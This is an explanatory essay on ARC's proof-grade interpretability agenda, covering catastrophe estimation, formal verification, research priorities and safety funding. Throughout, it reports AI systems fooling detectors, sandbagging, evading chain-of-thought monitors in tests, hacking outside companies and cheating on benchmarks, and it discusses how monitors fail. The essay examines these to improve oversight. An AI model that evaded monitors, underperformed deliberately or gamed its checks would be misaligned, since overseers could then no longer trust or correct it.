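The estimate is then of how often alarms occur, which can differ from how often catastrophes occur. If cameras are the detector, a perfectly accurate estimate would be close to zero both for an AI that guards a diamond and for one that tampers with the cameras. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe the general problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. A measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it, so the measure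 has to be very accurate if the system is very capable.

ARC has a partial answer for cases where the model has learned facts its overseers don't know. The explanation grows during training, so any fact the model learns should also reach the estimator. Winer's overview gives the example of a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but ruins the ozone layer. If the model has learned this and no human knows it, the estimate of catastrophe should include the damage. But this helps only if the detector would eventually detect the damage, and a model that hides the damage from the detector keeps the alarm rate low.

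#### Defining a property by what it causes

For deliberate deception, ARC would turn to mechanistic anomaly detection. If $C$ is the catastrophe detector and $A$ returns 1 when $C$ finds nothing wrong for an unusual reason, training would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big],$$

which is the probability that at least one of them raises an alarm. The catastrophe detector must first be so robust that a model can fool it only by setting out to do so. If models often fooled it by accident during training, the accidents would presumably become part of the normal explanation.

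In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the aim as identifying a property by its effects. A camera image, a weight sensor and a jeweller's report normally agree because the diamond is there. So "the diamond" could mean whatever causes that agreement, and nobody would have to define diamonds.

ARC is working on regularities inside computations, where every term has an exact meaning. It plans to move on to things people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. Hidden causes such as the diamond are the philosophically difficult part, and Christiano says his ideas about them are "far from a complete story". One commenter asked how anyone would know that a mechanism labelled "diamond" responds to diamonds and not to pictures of them, or to the habits of the people who labelled the data. If these always occurred together in the training data, the mechanism's behaviour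 on that data would not be enough to show which one it responds to.

Christiano also suggests a question that needs less philosophy, which is how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. He expects the estimate to rise sharply when a model begins a takeover, even though the estimator has no concept of "trying" to take over. If the model could hide the takeover from investigators, people could instead ask what they would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answering such questions would provide most of what people want, though it wouldn't be foolproof. But the answers depend on what investigators would see and conclude, so the calculation has to include people and their surroundings as well as the network.

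### Inputs that nobody can write down

The largest-of-four task has 16.8 million possible inputs, and a program can list them all. No such list or formula exists for what people will type into a chatbot next year, or for the web pages an agent will read.

One response is to prove something about a set of inputs so large that it must include real use. Gross suggests covering all token sequences up to some length. The value of such a proof depends heavily on whether it allows exceptions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any particular ten-token request turns up about once in $10^{47}$ random sequences of that length, so a model could mishandle every sensible request and still do very well on average over random sequences. A proof with no exceptions would cover the sensible requests too, but would be much harder to find.

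Gross's method makes it easy to change the input distribution later. It divides the inputs into cases, bounds the worst result in each, and adds up these bounds, weighted by how common each case is. The prover can therefore give some cases more weight without changing the proof strategy, though the resulting bound may be much worse.

ARC would learn the input distribution from samples. ARC argues that training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way. The learned distribution will never be exactly right, but a guarantee can tolerate some error. If the failure rate is at most $\delta$ on the learned distribution, and no input is more than $k$ times as common in real use as in that distribution, the real failure rate is at most $k\delta$. For example, a guarantee of at most one failure in a billion becomes at most one in a million if some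 kinds of request are up to a thousand times more common than expected. That would cover a lot of ordinary change in what users ask for.

The guarantee wouldn't cover an attacker, who can find a single input that makes the model fail and send it every time. No reasonable value of $k$ allows for that. Attackers also choose inputs because they mislead the model, so ARC's reason for trusting the data doesn't apply to those inputs. Winer makes an exception for people who tamper with the data a model learns from, but attackers can also wait until developers have deployed the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. ARC's plan to search for the most dangerous inputs addresses attacks more directly than a better description of typical use would, if the estimator stays accurate on the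 inputs the search finds.

The model can also change its own inputs. An office agent may read files it wrote earlier and receive replies to emails it sent. If some phrase makes it misbehave, it could write that phrase into a file that it will open later. Part of the data source is then the output of the model that ARC doesn't trust, so the distinction between a model that is optimised and a world that isn't no longer holds.

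This can happen without any bad intent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose safety record might stop being informative if human drivers became more aggressive around them. They say powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume the inputs will change. A prover could include files and replies in the calculation, but would then need a model of the people who write the replies.

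### Tools, memory and other agents

An office agent's behavior depends on its weights, its saved notes, its tools and the software that connects them. A prover can treat the notes and the tools' results as inputs, which makes the set of inputs much larger.

Continued learning is harder to accommodate, because even a single update to the weights produces a network that the theorem does not cover. ARC's explainer is supposed to work alongside training, so it might keep working while a deployed model learns, but the company would need a new estimate after each significant change.

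Separate guarantees about several agents may not amount to a guarantee about the group. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but cannot contact anyone outside the company, while another can write to customers but cannot read the files. If the first agent sends the second a summary of them, and the second forwards it to a customer, confidential data has left the company even though each agent kept to the property proved about it.

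Commenters on *Returning to ARC* asked Christiano whether his agenda covers models that keep learning, and whether it covers many agents interacting over long periods, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody answered either question in the thread.

### Alignment as a relation

Another commenter on Christiano's post raised the more fundamental objection that alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves, what they meant and what happens as a result. Following an instruction to the letter may be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts outside both the instruction and the model. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, you would need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how it affected other people and whether the employee could have asked. The weights determine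 which computation takes place, but not which differences between computations matter to people, so even a complete explanation of the network would leave someone to decide what counts as aligned.

Christiano doesn't answer this comment directly, but his replies to others suggest an answer. In his question about an investigation, people set the standard and the estimator only predicts what they would conclude. He also argues that if two models behave identically in training, training on behaviour can't distinguish between them, but training on a mechanistic estimate could penalise the one whose internal workings would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

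The commenter is right that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model is aligned. That matters less for takeover, because almost everyone would agree that it was a disaster and the difficulty is predicting it. With flattery, manipulation or excessive caution, people disagree about what went wrong even when they know all the facts, so a precise estimate of how the model will behave would leave most of the problem unsolved.

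### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring the surroundings into the proof. Their programme, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof or a bound showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

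For the office agent, the world model would describe who can read each folder and what happens to a web search after the agent sends it. The specification could then prohibit confidential data from reaching an outsider, instead of listing every action that might cause a leak.

If the verifier can show that each proposed action is safe, nobody has to know how the network came up with it. The programme therefore partly competes with proof-grade interpretability, although Dalrymple and colleagues also mention interpretability as a way to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify.

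A safety guarantee doesn't require the world model to predict everything. The model can allow for a range of human behaviour, and the verifier then has to show that the AI is safe throughout that range. The model can also be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps supports a probability of safety of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A bound of 99% over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step, which is very demanding for a model that includes people.

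Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI could carry out a complicated plan for taking control, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody could inspect.

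#### The critics

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs wouldn't make its software fail. According to one analysis, software faults account for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so removing all of them would leave the other 80%.

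Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A buyer can't easily check every transistor in a device, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. A theorem about a network's weights has the same problem. The developer can check that it is running the right weights, but everyone else has to trust the developer or have someone inspect its systems.

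Dickson's argument about biology is less decisive. To prove that a DNA synthesiser could never make anything harmful, he says, researchers would have to simulate a virus in a human body for years. The most advanced simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter replied that the proposal was much narrower, and Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That requires a list of dangerous sequences and a reliable way to recognise them, which is far easier than simulating a body. But Dickson also quotes their paper's broader aim of keeping the risk of harmful uses below a fixed bound, and his objection holds against that aim.

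Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks a developer that did this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

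Alfonseca and colleagues also use the theory of computation to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never takes an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects to popular accounts that took this to rule out safe design. Such results show that no single procedure can give the right verdict on every possible program, but someone may still be able to prove a property of a particular program, especially if its designers made it easy to analyse.

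### Narrower guarantees

The commenter who called alignment a relation still thought mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about more limited properties, such as whether a system accessed data it shouldn't have or took an irreversible action without confirmation. Dalrymple and colleagues add the examples of computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and translations of a program into another language that provably do the same thing as the original.

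For many of these properties, it would be better to prove something about the system around the network than about the network itself. The office agent's company could send all outgoing traffic through a small program that blocks confidential files, and prove that this program works. The guarantee would hold regardless of what the agent had learned or how many agents there were, as long as they had no other way to send data out.

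But the small program can block only what it recognises, and an agent might paraphrase a confidential file or hide its contents in an innocent-looking invoice. Blocking all traffic would be safe but would make the agent much less useful. On AXRP, Filan raised the related difficulty that aeroplanes still have pilots, apparently because simple software that handles every landing is hard to write. Gross accepted that some critical jobs may need a complicated system. For those jobs, he would have an AI build a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to prove things about.

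Guarantees about the network would be most useful for properties that no outside check can detect in a single output, such as whether a model deliberately does worse in some situations. Christiano's example is a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. The rules of chess define winning exactly, so an estimator could calculate the program's chance of winning from different positions and show where it drops, without any definition of "deciding" or "trying". Developers could apply the same method to a coding agent by comparing how often its programs would pass a fixed set of tests when its instructions mention a reviewer and when they don't. This comparison requires no definition of deception, but it would miss any flaw that the tests don't cover.

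## Whether the work is worth the researchers it takes

Someone who joins ARC gives up other safety work, which is also short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far too few researchers to pursue all the research directions they find exciting. So a promising project can still be the wrong one for the next researcher to join.

Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a bit of effort going to fundamentally new methods such as ARC's. Nanda's team thinks the next researcher should probably choose pragmatic work, because basic science already attracts more people than its value warrants.

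### What Christiano's estimate requires

Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He counts them as having broken down if developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

Christiano worries that many methods would fail at the same time. Attempts to shape how models generalise could all fail if capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up. Monitoring stops working once people can't recognise harmful behaviour even when someone points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem but might not provide a way to fix it. Developers could then slow down, but Christiano expects that to gain months or years, not decades, and someone would still have to find another approach. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single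 backup plan.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

The calculation behind such an estimate is

$$\text{relative reduction}=(p_1-p_0)\times s,$$

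where $p_1$ is the chance of success if ARC does the work now, $p_0$ is the chance that someone would succeed in time anyway, and $s$ is the share of takeover risk that success removes. The difference $p_1-p_0$ is the added chance of success.

Christiano doesn't give values for $p_0$ or $s$, but a rough example shows what $s$ might be. Suppose existing methods break down in 25% of possible futures, and AI takes over in half of those. Suppose it also takes over in 10% of the other futures, because developers make mistakes. The total risk is then $12.5\%+7.5\%=20\%$. If success at ARC prevented two thirds of the takeovers in the first group and none in the second, it would remove about 40% of the risk. Most rows of this table use that figure:

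| Assumption | Success with the work | Success without it | Share of risk removed | Relative reduction | A 20% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the chance of success depends on working now | 10% | 5% | 40% | 2% | 19.6% |
| All of it does, but success helps less | 10% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 19.6% |
| AI would probably redo the work in time | 10% | 9% | 40% | 0.4% | 19.92% |
| Success is ten times less likely | 1% | 0.5% | 40% | 0.2% | 19.96% |
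| Success is unlikely and AI would probably redo the work | 1% | 0.9% | 40% | 0.04% | 19.992% |

Disagreement about the chance of success matters most. Raising $s$ from 40% to its maximum of 100% would multiply the result by only 2.5, while informed people disagree about $p_1$ by more than a factor of ten. Christiano, who runs ARC and was recruiting for it in the same post, puts $p_1$ at 10%, while Matolcsi, who left ARC, puts it at about 0%. Matolcsi admits this might sound overconfident, but says that if he raised the number just to be safe, he would have to go back to ARC, given the stakes.

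That is a fair warning about this kind of calculation. The useful comparison is with what the same people could achieve elsewhere, because many long shots look like an excellent use of a few careers when considered alone. This work does even in the row where success has a 1% chance, which gives it one chance in 2,500 of preventing a takeover.

Suppose 20 people produce ARC's whole 2%, or 0.1% each on average, and 500 people improving existing methods could remove a quarter of the risk, or 0.05% each. On Christiano's figures, a researcher at ARC then does twice as much good as one of the 500, but only a fifth as much if the chance of success is 1%. The staff numbers are invented, but the example shows that a reasonable disagreement about one probability can reverse the decision.

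The next person may also contribute much more or less than the average. If ARC is missing one crucial idea, a twentieth theorist might add little. Christiano's first two openings were for an engineer to automate ARC's research and a chief of staff, which suggests he thinks ARC needs more than theorists. If Christiano is right that failure could well become clear within 6–12 months, the researchers could then move on, which would limit the time they lose.

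### Better execution of existing methods

The main alternative to ARC for an additional researcher is work on making present methods function better. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle keep working up to broadly superhuman AI, but that AI takes over anyway because developers use them badly. He calls this "one of the main arguments against" working on a project like ARC, and says that a technical person should by default work on reducing that kind of failure.

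OpenAI's latest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, provides some evidence that more work on existing methods still improves results. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company credits changes to the training data and to how it grades the model during training, neither of which required a complete explanation of the network.

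A commenter on Christiano's post thought much less of existing methods, arguing that developers mostly adjust rewards by hand and train the model on more examples of good behaviour, and that no technique now in use has a chance of working for much more capable systems. As evidence, the commenter cited an incident in which models hacked several outside companies from poorly supervised test environments and developers took weeks to notice. If the commenter is right, the chance that existing methods break down is far higher than 30%, and a backup plan is worth more. But the incident fits Christiano's view at least as well, because closer monitoring might have caught it.

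Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour. This is one of the most useful existing safeguards, and it is getting weaker. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

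These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Overall, Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text. But OpenAI takes the trend seriously and says the results show the need for ways to audit a model other than reading its chain of thought.

Changes in architecture may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra. These run the same layers several times, so a model can do more reasoning in its activations before it writes anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would follow and go further, until people couldn't read any of their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains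 of thought readable.

All this makes research on models' internals more valuable, but not necessarily ARC's kind. Researchers can already try a steering vector on a model like Astra, while ARC can't yet explain a network with 432 weights. Looping would probably also make ARC's task harder, because errors in its method for random networks grow with depth, and its calculations assume that each layer has independent weights, whereas a looped model reuses the same ones.

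### If AI systems do the research

Short timelines leave ARC less time to succeed, but the AI systems that shorten them might also do much of the research. These systems are already good at the kind of mathematics ARC depends on, though people still have to check a lot of their output.

#### Proofs

In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from expert mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

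Six months later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. An internal version of Astra found the arguments using about $2,000 of tokens at OpenAI's prices for Sol. People then worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the $2,000 excludes the human work and the cost of training the model.

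On 6 October OpenAI released far more results, in 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of related results, after an unreleased model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

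Human checking hasn't kept up with the proofs AI produces. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Fakti.bg adds that the error was in one paper and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

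These systems could probably help ARC prove general theorems, such as its result on wide random networks. It is less clear whether they could explain a particular trained network. Open problems in mathematics usually have short statements, and a solution may depend on one elegant idea. A large network has an enormous number of learned details, which may have no elegant explanation. ARC encouraged contestants in its White-Box Estimation Challenge to use language models, but the best methods in Phase 1 were still mostly forms of sampling.

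Someone would still have to confirm that a machine-checked proof about a network proves the theorem people need. That is far less work than checking the whole argument, which gives proofs an advantage over most research that AI systems produce.

An example from the comments on *Returning to ARC* shows what can go wrong without such a check. A reader posted an AI-written summary of a tool said to have explained several AlgZoo networks, including the one with 432 weights. The summary gives an accuracy of 0.953019 from both calculation and sampling. Two independent methods would agree this closely only by luck or with well over a hundred billion samples. The calculation may have just sorted the errors in a sample into categories and added them up again, which would always reproduce the sampled figure. Nobody else can easily check this, because the reader has kept the code private for fear of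 misuse.

#### Alignment experiments

AI systems can also speed up the more practical work that competes with proof-grade interpretability for each additional researcher. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote training methods and tried them on small models, and a separate program scored the results.

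The agents reduced all ten problems, and their best methods also helped on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. People submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and on all seven the agents' best method did better, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

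Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

People still had to choose and validate the benchmarks and set rules, which one monitoring program enforced by reading the agents' code. Monitoring found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others used training data that imitated the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules.

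*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found a larger role for people in a different task, creating new benchmarks. Human researchers were still pivotal there, especially in coming up with ideas, and agents were not good enough at finding where a system had cheated on its goal. The two results are compatible because improving a score is a different job from deciding what it should measure. The next human researcher may therefore add less than before by tuning models against existing benchmarks. Their help is worth more in designing tests, fixing weak monitoring, or working on questions that nobody has yet made precise.

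#### What people would still have to judge

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear standard, as when someone must decide how much a test on one model reveals about the next. The paper argues that alignment depends on many fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, so automated research could produce convincing but seriously mistaken safety assessments even if no AI intends to deceive.

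They expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training for human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake, so ten studies that seem to support each other could provide little more evidence than one. In other sciences, later results would eventually reveal the error, but here a developer might deploy a dangerous model before that happens.

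Proof-grade work looks better on this test than most alignment research because computers can check proofs and many of the estimates. But two parts of ARC's plan are still vague. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so an agent rewarded for accuracy could submit sampling disguised as a mechanistic estimate. And people would have to judge whether success on easier cases carries over to catastrophes too rare to sample.

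#### Whether an early start would help

Suppose ARC's agenda needs ten years of human work, and future AI systems could do all of it a hundred times faster. They would finish in about five weeks, so doing the work now would save only that much time later. But if one of those years goes into something AI can't speed up, doing that part now would save the whole year.

Christiano expects such bottlenecks. He thinks AI systems may still produce conceptual research that looks good but is poor, and that even very competent systems will find it hard to divide a project among many copies over a short period. People would also need time to understand an AI's solution in an unfamiliar field before they could trust it, while also dealing with urgent threats. ARC wants its automation lead to systematise its use of AI before then and secure access to models and computing power.

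Early work could also become obsolete if AI changes a great deal. Christiano thinks this is unlikely because his 2016 guess at what transformative AI would look like still seems to him a good description of AI in 2026. He suspects that AI will change even less between now and broadly superhuman AI.

If he is right about the bottlenecks, some parts of the research deserve people's time much more than others. A good definition of an explanation, or a set of test networks like AlgZoo, would give future AI systems something precise to work on. Persuading a developer to run an explaining algorithm from the start of training could take months, however clever the AI is. Analysing one more tiny network by hand seems a poorer use of time, unless researchers learn from it what to ask for.

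### Smaller payoffs and possible harm

ARC's work might be worth something even if its full plan fails. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, justifies the agenda mainly by an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers can convincingly apply to neural networks. He expects the framework to be useful for much the same reasons that it would be useful if people fully explained a network themselves.

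But to be useful for alignment, the framework would still have to handle facts learned from real data, and ARC would need a practical way to find explanations. So the framework may not be much more likely to succeed than the whole plan.

Matolcsi thinks ARC's plan probably won't work, but he sees a decent chance that ARC will discover a practical technique along the way, as interpretability researchers did with sparse autoencoders. He considers this a weak reason to pursue the plan, and believes that ARC's staff would choose other jobs if they shared his view of its chances. Researchers who want a practical technique can also look for one directly.

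The value of compact proofs for grading explanations depends less on success in the distant future, because they have already exposed gaps in published explanations of group-operation networks. As AI systems produce more of the explanations, a few people developing better ways to grade them could improve the work of many others. But most of the explanations to be graded will be about large networks, which these proofs don't yet cover.

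Success could also do harm. Another commenter on Christiano's post called the agenda "clearly dual use", because anyone who finds a greatly compressed explanation of how an AI does something could probably build an AI that does it more efficiently. The discovery of induction heads, which led to better language model designs, is a modest precedent.

The worry applies less directly to ARC's explanations, which may be as large as the networks themselves. But ARC conjectures that there are estimators that improve faster with extra computation than any empirical method. If someone finds them, developers might use them to train more capable models with less computation. ARC's one small attempt at such training was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, so this isn't yet a practical concern.

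A complete estimate of the project's value would subtract this harm. If publishing the research sped up AI enough to raise takeover risk by a relative 0.5%, Christiano's 2% benefit would fall to 1.5%. For someone who gives ARC a 1% chance of success and expects a 0.2% benefit, the same harm would make the project worse than doing nothing. That person would have reason to publish tests and negative results freely, but to hold back an efficient new estimator until safety researchers had considered how developers might use it.

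## How funding and attention have moved since 2024

Whether the next recruit to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would do more good elsewhere depends partly on how many people already do each kind of work. In September 2026, ARC listed five full-time researchers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Mechanistic interpretability has hundreds of researchers, so ARC makes up at most a few percent of the field.

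Figures for interpretability in general are therefore of very little use for measuring proof-grade work. They aren't much of a guide to ambitious interpretability either, because the hundreds of people counted include some who want to understand networks completely and others who have given up on that goal. Researchers can also move from one group to the other without changing employer, as Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did.

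### ARC's staff and leadership

ARC's staff has changed considerably in a short time. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in the "shallow review" survey of AI safety research, lists Mark Xu, Eric Neyman, Lecomte and George Robinson as working on the agenda. The latest papers in the entry are from 2025. In September 2026, Lecomte was the only one of the four on ARC's list of full-time researchers. Xu and Neyman wrote the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence with Christiano, so two of the three people who first set out the theory no longer work on it full-time at ARC.

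A staff list doesn't show why someone left or whether they still contribute. Robinson, for example, is a co-author of ARC's 2026 paper on wide random networks. David Matolcsi, who left in January 2025, published his reasons, which concerned the agenda itself.

ARC's leadership also changed. Christiano, who founded ARC, went to work for the US government as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hilton was ARC's executive director until August 2026, when Christiano returned to the post and Hilton became vice-president of research. Christiano remains a technical adviser to the government centre. He plans to focus mainly on ARC's core agenda for six months, and says he may later spend more time on advising again.

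Christiano expects the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to grow rapidly over the next few months and to open another round of hiring for researchers, though he gives no target. ARC has a team of five, so even very fast growth would leave it small. It says it will keep working on similar theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about solving them or is large enough to branch out. In the longer run it expects to add empirical research, forecasting and policy, so its headcount might become a worse measure of proof-grade work as it grows.

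ARC has few staff, and some of them have meanwhile worked on attracting outsiders. AIcrowd lists Christiano, Hilton and Wu among the five organisers of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, ARC's contest for predicting the average outputs of random networks.

### Researchers who changed course

Eight people wrote the 2024 compact-proofs paper. Four of them, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Chun Hei Yip and Lawrence Chan, also worked on the follow-up about clock arithmetic. By early 2025 Gross and Agrawal were also founding a start-up for provable software, and software is much easier to prove things about than a trained network.

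At DeepMind, Nanda's whole team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability in December 2025. In a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda described how the team now chooses its projects. It starts from everything that might help artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) go well, then narrows the list:

1. Keep the problems that somebody has to solve for things to go well.
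2. Of those, keep the ones where interpretability researchers have an advantage over other people.
3. Of those, keep the ones that researchers can study on today's models.

In the second step, Nanda includes experience in investigating why a model did something, even without looking at its internals. For example, a model that puts a serious security hole in the code that monitors it might be sabotaging its developers or might be confused. Nanda thinks interpretability researchers are well placed to find out which.

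The team still does some research that starts from curiosity. Its members had recently been reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3, looking for strange behaviour. But they aim to stop exploring after about two weeks and find an objective task that would show whether they have learned anything true and useful. If they find none, they try another approach or problem.

ARC's agenda would probably not pass this selection, because ARC has no method it can try on a frontier model and two weeks is very little time to develop a new theory. So the change took a prominent team out of ambitious interpretability and made the team less likely to take up proof-grade work. A count of interpretability researchers would show no change, because the same people still worked on understanding models.

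Other researchers haven't all followed, as Leo Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability shows.

### Grants and prizes

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported ARC early on. In July 2025 it listed two grants to ARC, for $265,000 and $1.25 million. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) dates the larger one to November 2022 and describes it as two years of general support, following a grant that March.

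The two years from November 2022 ended in late 2024, so these grants don't show what has paid for ARC's work since then. The money may not all have gone to the theory either, because general support could also have paid for ARC's separate team that evaluated AI models, which later became the independent organisation METR.

Open Philanthropy's broader funding for safety research grew. In April 2022 it recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects that worked with deep learning, including David Bau's interpretability research (Good Ventures, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, 2022). In early 2025 it invited proposals again and planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough, according to a passage quoted in a message to an Auburn University mailing list (Narayanan, 2025).

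The $40 million was planned spending, not grants already made, and it was for many kinds of technical safety research. Within interpretability, Open Philanthropy invited work ranging from crude but useful techniques to attempts to break a network down completely into understandable parts. It said that interpretability's practical applications had so far been limited and that it had seldom beaten methods that ignore a model's internals. Some months later, Nanda's team announced much the same conclusion.

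Open Philanthropy's call for proposals included proof-grade work. It listed "white-box estimation of rare misbehavior", a topic very close to ARC's low probability estimation, and grouped it with theory under the heading of trust from first principles. People who wanted to do ARC's kind of research could therefore apply, but inviting applications on a topic does not mean funding it on a large scale.

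#### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. In the first half of 2026, it announced the fund's first 60 grants and a new total of £27 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this. Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also back the fund, but the announcement doesn't give their shares.

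AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

A count of interpretability grants could easily miss proof-grade work because of how AISI classifies research. ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* reproduces AISI's list of priority areas, ordered from most theoretical to most empirical, with interpretability eighth. But UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* puts the estimation of rare, dangerous behaviour in the fourth area, between economic theory and learning theory.

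AISI's announcement doesn't divide the money by area. It describes three of the 60 projects, and none of them sets out to explain a trained network's weights:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. AISI compares this to a prover and a verifier, but the two parts exchange ordinary language, not mathematical proofs.
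- Economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method designed to behave according to a known probability distribution. Researchers usually can't predict which of many possible solutions training will reach, and this might help them to do so.

The last of these is closest to proof-grade work, since its goal is calculated predictions. But it would predict where training is likely to end up, while ARC wants to predict what a particular trained network will do.

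In March 2026, UK AISI told applicants in *Our priority research areas* to expect a new round of the programme that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason. AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. The pause affects every area the fund covered, so it isn't evidence that AISI has lost interest in interpretability or in proof-grade work.

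#### ARC's contest

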